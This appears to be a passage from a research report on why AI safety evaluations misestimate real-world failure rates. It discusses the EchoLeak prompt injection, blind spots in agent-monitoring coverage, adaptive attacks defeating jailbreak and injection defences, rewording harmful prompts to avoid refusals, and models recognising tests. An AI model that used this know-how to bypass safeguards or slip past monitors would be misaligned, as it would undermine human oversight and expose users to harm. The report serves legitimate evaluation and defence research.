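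Tests with short conversations can understate this kind of failure in two ways. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a test with one reply per conversation would find a failure rate of 0.1%, but a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply, even if the model behaves the same way throughout. OpenAI also described how the chance per reply can rise during a conversation. If it rose to 0.5% after the first hundred replies, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in the conversation would be 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test and a measurement in use must count failures the same way, either per reply or per conversation.

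OpenAI published its first figure for long conversations two months later. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI tested them on a new set of long conversations, which it built from real-world scenarios and selected for being likely to make the model fail. The failure rate in ordinary long conversations may therefore well be below 5%. Because the set was new, the result doesn't show how well OpenAI's earlier tests had predicted the weakness.

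OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that, after another round of changes, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after. If the 50% figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% before the changes. If it means a rise of 50 percentage points, the share was at most 50%. Either way, the model had previously failed in at least a third of these test conversations. The figure might instead mean that unsafe responses fell by half, in which case the earlier failure rate could have been lower.

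A starting failure rate of a third or more would seem inconsistent with October's 95% reliability. The tests most likely differed in difficulty or in what they counted as a safe response. Neither number measures ChatGPT's overall reliability in long conversations, because both come from cases that OpenAI deliberately made difficult.

The May changes also addressed warning signs spread over several conversations. A request can look harmless in a new chat if the model has no access to what the same person wrote the day before. OpenAI now uses a separate model to write short notes about earlier safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in serious cases. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A test that starts every conversation afresh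 would miss both the weakness and the improvement.

### Test scores and estimates from live traffic

OpenAI's October 2025 figures also allow a rare comparison between tests and real use. The company compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 with an update deployed on 3 October. For three sensitive topics, it reported both versions' scores on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations and estimated how far failures had fallen in live traffic. A failure is a response that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for the topic.

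| Topic | Test failure rate, August version | Test failure rate, October version | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The test closely matched live traffic for self-harm and suicide but overstated the improvement for severe symptoms and emotional reliance. For severe symptoms, the share of original failures that remained after the update was about three times as high in live traffic (35%) as in the test (11%). The ratio for emotional reliance was similar.

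Part of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI chose the test cases. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so the older model looks worse than it would on a fresh set of equally difficult conversations. OpenAI didn't select the cases for the new model's failures, so the new model had an advantage that it would not have in live traffic.

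Two older self-harm tests, by contrast, underestimated the improvement. Failures fell by 44% and 47% on these tests, compared with the 65% OpenAI estimated for live traffic. The comparison is loose because the older tests counted only content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The live-traffic estimate also reflects other safeguards OpenAI introduced in the same period, which a test of the model alone would leave out.

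None of this gives a gap ratio for the failure rates themselves, because OpenAI published percentage reductions for live traffic without the failure rate they apply to. It warned that the error rates in its tests do not represent ordinary traffic. What counts as a failure is also somewhat uncertain, since clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

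The two new tests did not exist when the August version of GPT-5 launched. OpenAI later ran them on that version, which gave acceptable responses in only 27% of the mental health cases. In August, the company had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Both results can be true, since a model can improve substantially on its predecessor and still fail most of the hard cases.

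Small user trials are unlikely to fill this gap. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A week-long trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to reveal anything but a drastic change in how the model responds to them.

### Filters that missed what they should have blocked

OpenAI also reported in its August statement that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was. OpenAI responded by adjusting the thresholds, the scores at which a classifier blocks a reply. Lowering a threshold raises recall but also the false positive rate, so test results from before the adjustment no longer describe either.

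Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, uses a classifier to detect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone places instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an attack of that name got past the classifier and several other defences in the live product. An outsider could extract data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

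Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and that customers did not need to do anything.

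EchoLeak was a deliberate attack, but its potential victims were people using Copilot normally. Several layers of defence failed together. An attacker who designs one email to get past every defence can have a success rate far higher than the product of the defences' separate failure rates, and can send the same email to many people.

One successful email is not enough to calculate a gap ratio, because it does not show what share of malicious emails the classifier missed. The classifier could have had 99% recall on a large set of known injections and still missed the EchoLeak email. That score would have stayed the same from January to May, while Microsoft already knew of an attack that the filter did not stop.

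### Traffic that a monitor never reads

Another weakness of monitors is that they can only flag what reaches them. OpenAI uses AI models to watch its AI agents, which carry out tasks such as coding, for signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that this system did not cover reinforcement learning training runs when researchers from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research began reviewing it in July 2026.

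The reviewers also estimated that the monitor could have read 75% to 94% of the agents' traffic for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The estimate applies to the system on and before 21 July. Rein and Kaufman note in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they did not evaluate changes OpenAI was already making.

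Coverage matters because it limits recall for the whole system:

overall recall = share of harmful cases the monitor reads × recall on the cases it reads.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reads. If it reads 75% to 94% of all traffic, and misbehaviour is equally common in the rest, it catches between 68% and 85% of all misbehaviour. But misbehaviour may be more common in the unread traffic. If half of it happened there, the monitor would catch only 45% overall, although it would still score 90% in a test where it reads everything.

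According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits are useful because a monitor may do better on recorded incidents, which somebody noticed, than on incidents that everyone missed. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. That should narrow the gap in coverage, though some uses were still unmonitored.

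### Why a loss of recall goes unseen

A monitor that checks every conversation can still get much worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The table compares the alarms at two levels of recall.

| | 90% recall | 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 9 | 5 |
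| Harmless conversations flagged | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Total alarms | About 1,009 | About 1,005 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 1 | 5 |

If the monitor's recall fell from 90% in testing to 50% in use, it would miss five times as many harmful conversations, a gap ratio of 5, but the number of alarms would fall by only 0.4%.

A fall of about four flags per million conversations would be too small to notice. If false alarms occur independently, their number will typically vary by about 32 from one batch of a million conversations to the next, eight times the fall caused by the loss of recall. Collecting more data would help only in principle, because it would take around 500 million conversations before the change and as many after it to distinguish the fall from chance, and the false positive rate would have to stay almost perfectly constant throughout. A rise from 0.1% to 0.1004%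 would hide the loss completely.

Staff could read all of the roughly 1,000 alarms and count the real ones. They would then find five harmful conversations where they used to find nine, which is more informative than the total number of alarms. But they could not tell whether the monitor had become worse, users had sent fewer harmful messages, or the drop was due to chance. A monitor that flags nine harmful conversations on average will flag five or fewer about 12% of the time.

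A developer cannot estimate a monitor's recall from its alarm log alone, because the log leaves out the harmful conversations that the monitor missed. The developer needs some conversations that it knows to be harmful without relying on the monitor. It can get these by having people label a sample of traffic or by planting test cases.

Labelling a random sample is slow when harm is this rare. At 50% recall, five harmful conversations raise no alarm, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of the conversations that raised no alarm would have only a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Reviewers can improve their odds by concentrating on topics or accounts where harm is more likely, but they may then overlook harm elsewhere.

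Planted cases reveal a drop in recall much sooner. If a developer inserts 100 harmful conversations of its own, the monitor should flag about 90 of them at the old recall and about 50 at the new one. Chance could hardly produce a difference that large. But this method measures recall only for the kinds of harm the developer thought to plant. If real users switch to another language or a new subject, the monitor may miss their harmful conversations while still catching the planted ones. Other methods for detecting drift can show that traffic has changed, but without labels they cannot show what happened to recall.

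If the developer feeds the planted cases directly to the monitor, the monitor may catch nearly all of them even though a category of real traffic never reaches it. To also reveal such gaps, the cases have to start where real conversations start, in every product and type of run the monitor is supposed to cover.

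## How the strength of the test attack changes the result

Planted test cases reveal only the kinds of failure that the developer thought of, and attack tests are similarly limited to the attacks that the testers chose. Weak attacks can make a poor safeguard look almost perfect. In GAO's covert tests, prewritten prompts failed on all four chatbots, but prompts that the investigators improvised worked on all of them.

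### Static and adaptive tests

A static test shows whether the safeguard stops a fixed list of attacks that have worked before, often on other models. The tester runs each attack against the safeguard and counts the successes. An adaptive test shows whether a given attacker, who may be a person or a program, can find an attack that the safeguard doesn't stop. The attacker tries an attack on the protected system, sees how close it came and uses that to write the next one, until an attack works or the budget runs out.

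A safeguard can block nearly every prompt on a list of published jailbreaks and still be easy to beat. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 800 published jailbreaks and tests it on another 200 from the same collections. The classifier may learn to recognise phrases that many of the jailbreaks share, and so block nearly all of the 200. An attacker whose first message is blocked can then rewrite it without those phrases. Keeping the 200 test prompts out of training doesn't solve this, because they still resemble the training prompts far more than a new attack would.

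### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran adaptive tests on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that their defence missed almost no attacks.

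For each defence, the researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose the attack they thought most likely to work. One attack used a search program in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. Another trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts per case. They used a third, which requires access to the model's internal calculations, on only one defence. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

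| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text so that the model can tell instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful replies | 100% |
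| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections when it acts as an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input makes a detector model fail to repeat a secret key | Every case tested |
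| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

The benchmarks differed, so small differences between rows mean little. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel failed completely. MetaSecAlign was the only defense whose original result was a definite number, and the attack success rate against it rose from 2% to 96%, a factor of 48. PIGuard held up best, but an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it.

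*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers. They made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and reached a 100% attack success rate on both released models. The defence's developers had therefore used a suitable kind of attack but had not adapted it to the defence.

The human contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the humans because it compares the combined results of up to several hundred people with a single run of the program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

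Most human submissions failed. When Spotlighting protected GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions worked, but at least one succeeded in every scenario. The safeguard's failure rate in the same contest was therefore under 1% when counted by submission and 100% when counted by scenario.

### What the ratios measure

Both sets of results come from tests, so they give no gap ratio. But if real attackers were as strong as the adaptive ones, it would be the adaptive success rate divided by the static one. We can calculate this for several defences because Nasr and colleagues ran one fixed attack template and the search program on the same benchmark, using 80 agent tasks. The table shows the results for two underlying models.

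| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static, adaptive | Ratio | MetaSecAlign 70B: static, adaptive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 100% | 3.3 | 5%, 96% | 19 |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 3.5 | 1%, 99% | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 4.5 | 4%, 99% | 25 |
| Protect AI | 15%, 90% | 6.0 | 6%, 94% | 16 |
| PromptGuard | 26%, 94% | 3.6 | 4%, 95% | 24 |
| Model Armor | 28%, 90% | 3.2 | 4%, 82% | 21 |
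| PIGuard | 0%, 71% | Undefined | 0%, 64% | Undefined |
| MELON | 0%, 89% | Undefined | 0%, 84% | Undefined |

For most of the defences, the ratio is close to that of the same model with no added defence, so it mainly reflects how well the fixed template worked on the underlying model. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist template attacks. That training cut the template's success rate from 35% to 5% but the search program's only from 100% to 96%, so it gave very little protection against anything other than the attack used in the test.

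When nearly every adaptive attack succeeds, the ratio is roughly 1 divided by the static success rate, so the safeguards that do best against static attacks have the highest ratios. Spotlighting's ratio of 99 depends on one successful static attack out of 80, and a second success would have halved it.

A static failure rate of zero makes the ratio meaningless. PIGuard on Gemini had no failures in 80 cases in the static test, but failed 71% of the time under the stronger attack. OpenAI's half-failure correction would give a ratio of about 115, but that number mostly reflects the size of the static test. Reporting "0 of 80" and "71%" side by side is more informative.

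A 0% attack success rate also can't show differences between safeguards. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked, with or without an added defence, but the search program's success rate ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI.

### Better static attacks narrow the gap

Static attacks can be much stronger than a published template. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of eight defences on Gemini 2.0. The attacker's goal was to make the assistant leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. The researchers first ran three attack programs against the undefended model and tried the resulting attacks, unchanged, on each defended version. They then ran the same programs directly against each defended version.

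Against Spotlighting, the three unchanged attacks succeeded 13%, 18% and 75% of the time, and their adapted versions succeeded 65%, 82% and 82%. Adapting either of the two weaker attacks raised its success rate by a factor of about 5, but the best adapted attack succeeded only 1.1 times as often as the best unchanged one. Trying several good unchanged attacks and taking the highest success rate closed most of the gap between unchanged and adapted attacks.

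Two defences held up reasonably well. A warning placed at the end of the prompt let the best unchanged attack through in 6% of cases and the best adapted attack through in 11%. For a classifier that judged whether the assistant's response made sense given the user's request, the rates were 0.4% and 3%. The classifier's ratio of 7.5 between these rates is high, but the lower rate comes from only two failures in 500 cases.

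Adapting the attack made it less successful in 8 of 24 comparisons. In the most striking case, against a classifier that compared the assistant's response with the retrieved text, the best unchanged attack succeeded 68% of the time and the best adapted one only 15%. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give an attack program poor feedback while remaining vulnerable. An adaptive test can therefore overstate a safeguard's strength too, so testers should run both unchanged and adapted attacks and report the higher success rate.

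### Layered classifiers

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested layered safeguards by placing one classifier before Qwen3-14B, an open model, and another after it. It set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defence because this is stricter than most products could tolerate.

An existing attack that rewords requests never succeeded against the guarded model on a set of clearly dangerous requests, even with 40 rewordings of each. An attack aimed at the safeguard's separate layers succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The existing attack had worked better than the layered one against the unguarded model, so a tester who chose attacks by their success there would have picked the one that failed against the guarded model.

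The 71% is the best result from four finished versions of the attack. Developing it took 507 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. When the researchers developed the attack on a substitute system, development took 15 hours and the attack succeeded on 33% of requests. This still required some access to the target, because they saved time by trying candidates on its individual classifiers.

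The output classifier also read each reply only after it was complete. McKenzie and colleagues expect the attack with the 33% success rate would fail against a classifier that checks a reply as the model writes it. They found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, but the success rates apply only to their own system.

### Attempts, skill and access

The search program had up to 800 tries and the fixed template only one, so the extra tries alone could explain part of the difference between them. Two studies suggest that adapting to earlier results also helps. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent tries or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, especially when it had many queries.

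*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Gemma 3. Quadrupling the number of trial runs used to choose an attack raised the risk remaining after the defence from 0.53 to 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the attack with the defence in mind raised it to 0.85, even without the extra trial runs. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 in every condition, so a stronger attack does not always change the result much.

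More skilled attackers also do better against the same safeguard. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. An unchanged safeguard may therefore become easier to break after release, as attackers gain access to better models.

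A single experienced red-teamer chose FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks, which beat Grok and Gemini far more often than random ones did. Timm and colleagues did not tune these attacks to any particular model, so they expect a more targeted effort would have found more that worked. Their study included no adaptive attacks.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with both replayed and adaptive attacks. None of the replayed attacks, which were prompt injections that people had written for a 2025 contest, succeeded. GPT-Red, an attacker model that could practise on GPT-5.6, succeeded in under 4% of attempts in the same setting. The gap is far smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On strong attacks and whole scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 failed between 11% and just under 50% of the time.

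The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between two safeguards. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training, allowing ten queries per request. The extra training cut the success rate of an attack that rewrites prompts from 98% to 75%, but raised that of an attack that uses the model's internal calculations from 36% to 67%. Which version is safer therefore depends on whether attackers can download the model, since that gives them the access the second attack needs.

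### Do real attackers work this hard?

Most people who misuse a chatbot don't have 500 hours of high-end computing or an attacker model trained by OpenAI. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a vulnerability matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the cost, so a defence can protect by making attacks expensive as well as by making them fail. Repeated attempts also risk detection, which is one reason *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the attacks it compares equal query budgets. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored such limits because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, but they accept that classifiers can stop unsophisticated attackers.

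But only one person has to find a method that works, and others can then copy it. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the computing for the 71% attack on layered classifiers would cost about $1,500, or $1.50 each if split among a thousand users. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a study that identified 131 communities that share jailbreaks on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Developers read these forums too, and Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of popular prompts to work less well because companies block them. The underlying techniques often still work when the prompts are reworded.

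Adapting an attack can also take few queries. The search program typically needed only 14 in the cases where it beat Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The disagreement is largely about how many attackers end up with a working method. Suppose a safeguard fails against 1% of attackers without such a method and 95% of those with one. If 1 in 100 attackers has a working method, the overall failure rate is about 2%, twice the static result. If 30 in 100 do, the rate is about 29%. None of these studies measured what share of real misusers have a working method.

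The objection about cost is strongest for a hosted chatbot whose developer can ban accounts and patch weaknesses quickly, and where one success does limited harm, such as producing an offensive joke. In that case, a varied static test may be a fair guide to what most attackers achieve. The objection is much weaker for models that anyone can download, because attackers can practise in private and the developer cannot patch the downloaded copies. It is also weak for help with weapons capable of mass casualties, where even one success may be unacceptable, and for assistants that read email or web pages, where one skilled attacker can send the same injection to thousands of people.

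## How the choice and realism of test inputs change the result

Even when testers never adapt their attacks, their choice of prompts can change a safeguard's measured failure rate as much as the attacker's skill does. The rate depends on conversation length, since safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. It also depends on whether the safeguard's training included the prompts, how openly they state a harmful purpose, which language they are in, and how much they look like a test.

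### Familiar prompts

Besides learning phrases that many harmful prompts share, a classifier may have trained on the same prompts that testers later use, because many of the best-known collections are public. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data "contamination."

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that anyone can download and place in front of a chatbot. He ran each on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he created for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 percentage points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

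Of the 145 unseen prompts, 135 were requests that a guardrail should block. The largest groups were framed as research (47 prompts) or as routine business (28), and most of the others had ten prompts each. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the whole set, but in a group of ten, one prompt changes the result by ten points.

The comparison is also distorted because accuracy includes harmless prompts that the guardrail correctly lets through, and the public set had 500 harmless prompts while the unseen set had only 10. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it was trained on neither. The study's separate totals for harmful and harmless prompts allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless unseen prompts.

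| Guardrail | Accuracy: public, unseen | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful unseen prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0%, 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8%, 46.9% | 82% to 83% | 43% to 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2%, 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1%, 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

Qwen3Guard was much worse at catching harmful prompts in the unseen set. It missed at least 64% of them, compared with about 10% in the public set, a miss rate six to eight times as high. But LlamaGuard's loss of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets.

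The smaller Granite model performed consistently but poorly on both familiar and unseen prompts. Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. The larger Granite model looks better still, since it did about as well as the smaller one on unseen prompts and far better on familiar ones. In 11.1% of cases, the smaller model wrote a full reply to the prompt instead of classifying it.

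Contamination would explain Qwen3Guard's result, but Young only infers it from the drop in accuracy. He acknowledges that the guardrails may instead have learned the style of the public prompts, or that the new prompts may be harder. He wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to work. Some may not deserve blocking. One of his examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a security trainer could ask for good reasons.

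A cleaner test would use new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones and cover the same subjects. Contamination would be an unlikely explanation if Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, and a very likely one if it caught only a third.

### Openly harmful wording

Many test prompts are worded in ways that make their harmful intent obvious. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two widely used prompt collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on trigger words and phrases such as "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled criminals rarely write like this. A model can therefore pass the test just by refusing prompts that contain such phrases.

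Two researchers at the data-labelling company Labelbox had a language model reword harmful prompts to remove the trigger words while keeping the harmful purpose and the details. They sent the original and reworded versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. An attack counted as successful only if another model judged the reply both harmful and usable in the real world (Golchin, *The AI safety illusion*, 2026).

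| Collection | Average success rate, original wording | Average success rate, reworded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% | 23 |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% | 7.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% | 25 |

The researchers had not used StrongREJECT when they designed the rewording, so the effect isn't limited to the prompts they developed it on.

Removing trigger words may not account for all of these very large effects. The rewording also changed the context of some requests, which can weaken a safeguard by itself. Some of the new versions may also have lost part of their harmful meaning, which would make answering them a less serious failure. Requiring replies to be usable in the real world reduces this second problem, but depends on the grading model's judgement.

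These studies also don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of familiarity. The reworded prompts and Young's unseen prompts were both new to the models and less blunt, so each study partly measures the effect the other was testing. Separating the two effects would take four sets of prompts: familiar and blunt, familiar and less blunt, new and blunt, and new and less blunt.

The effect in real use depends on how people phrase harmful requests. Suppose 80% of these requests are as blunt as AdvBench's and 20% resemble the reworded version. At the average rates above, about 21% of harmful requests would succeed, more than five times the rate in the original test. The success rate would be closer to the test result if a larger share of requests were blunt.

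AdvBench also contains many near-duplicate prompts, which make a good score look more certain than it is. By Golchin and Wetter's similarity measure, more than 45% of its 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the collection, and over 11% are almost exact copies. If a safeguard had no failures on 520 distinct requests, its true failure rate on such requests would be below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the collection contains only 250 distinct requests, that limit rises to 1.2%.

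### Language

Earlier studies found that safeguards often work less well outside English, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese. A higher attack success rate in Swahili could mean that the safeguard is weaker there, or that translation turned a request into a different and harder one. The rate alone doesn't separate these causes.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An examiner who has many pupils' answers to the same questions can estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the pupils are AI models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. For model *j*, prompt *i* and language *L*, the formula is

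P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub> × [(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean:

- θ: how safe the model is in English
- δ: how much safer or less safe this model is in the other language
- β: how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ: how much harder the language makes prompts in general
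- τ: how much harder the language makes this particular prompt
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

A model with θ = 3 has an 88% chance of replying safely to an English prompt with β = 1 and α = 1, because the difference between θ and β is 2. If the chance were only 73%, the difference would be 1, and either a harder prompt (β = 2) or a weaker safeguard (θ = 2) could be responsible. Telling them apart requires the rest of the data, because a harder prompt also lowers other models' chances of replying safely, while a weaker safeguard also lowers the same model's chances on other prompts.

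If every prompt is harder in Bengali, either the language term (γ) or the separate terms for each prompt (τ) could account for the difference, so comparing languages requires an extra assumption. The researchers chose 40 "anchor" prompts that had given similar results across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. For the remaining prompts, they assumed that most values of τ were small unless the data supported larger ones.

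If every developer's safeguards are weaker in Bengali, the formula attributes the shared weakness to the language rather than to the safeguards. The method is therefore better for comparing models than for explaining why they all do badly.

The researchers sent 315 prompts in each of ten languages to 61 configurations (models with particular sampling settings), repeating each request ten times, and collected 1.9 million replies. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English, including all 16 of Grok's and all four of DeepSeek's. Grok's average failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

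An English-only test would have overstated the failure rate of Grok's safeguards in Bengali by a factor of 1.8. If harmful requests were split evenly between English and Bengali, the combined failure rate would be about 17%, and the English test would have overstated it by a factor of 1.3. For many GPT models, an English-only test would have understated both rates.

A failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali, since Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of its replies. The pattern also appeared in a second collection of prompts, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. The counts exaggerate how widespread the pattern is, though, because the same model can be counted up to four times, once for each sampling setting.

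Translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few errors were severe. In one prompt, a request to "hot-wire a car" became a request to warm one, so a safe reply to it would not show whether the safeguard works.

Models were also less consistent in the less common languages, more often refusing a prompt on one try and answering it on another. A test that sends each prompt once will therefore give noisier results in those languages.

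The formula can also help predict results in an untested language. When the researchers left out one language, the formula still separated safe replies from unsafe ones fairly well, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Methods that relied on past failure rates for each language did no better than guessing. For a new family of models, however, looking up how other models had done on the same prompt in the same language worked slightly better than the formula.

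### Prompts that look like a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and newer models have made the problem more pressing. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will overstate its safety. The test could also understate its safety, since a model might comply with a harmful request if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

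Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They used a monitor to find places where the original model's reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its alignment. They also counted instances of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the developer will grade or oversee the model.

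| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector's near-perfect score shows that a model can recognise these tests when asked, but not that the original model noticed it was being tested during the task or behaved differently as a result. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

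These tests covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating on tasks, but included no standard test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the 98.9% to 100% range may not apply to jailbreak tests. Replies regenerated from real conversations came much closer to real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures.

A short formula shows why recognition and behaviour need separate measurements:

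failure rate in the test = a × f<sub>aware</sub> + (1 − a) × f<sub>unaware</sub>.

Here *a* is the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, and the two *f*s are its failure rates when it does and doesn't recognise them. If the two rates are equal, awareness has no effect, even at *a* = 100%. Suppose instead that the model fails in 2% of cases when unaware and never when aware, and that it rarely mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises 41% of test cases, the measured failure rate will be 1.2%, and the gap ratio will be about 1.7. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate will be 0.02%, and the ratio will be about 100.

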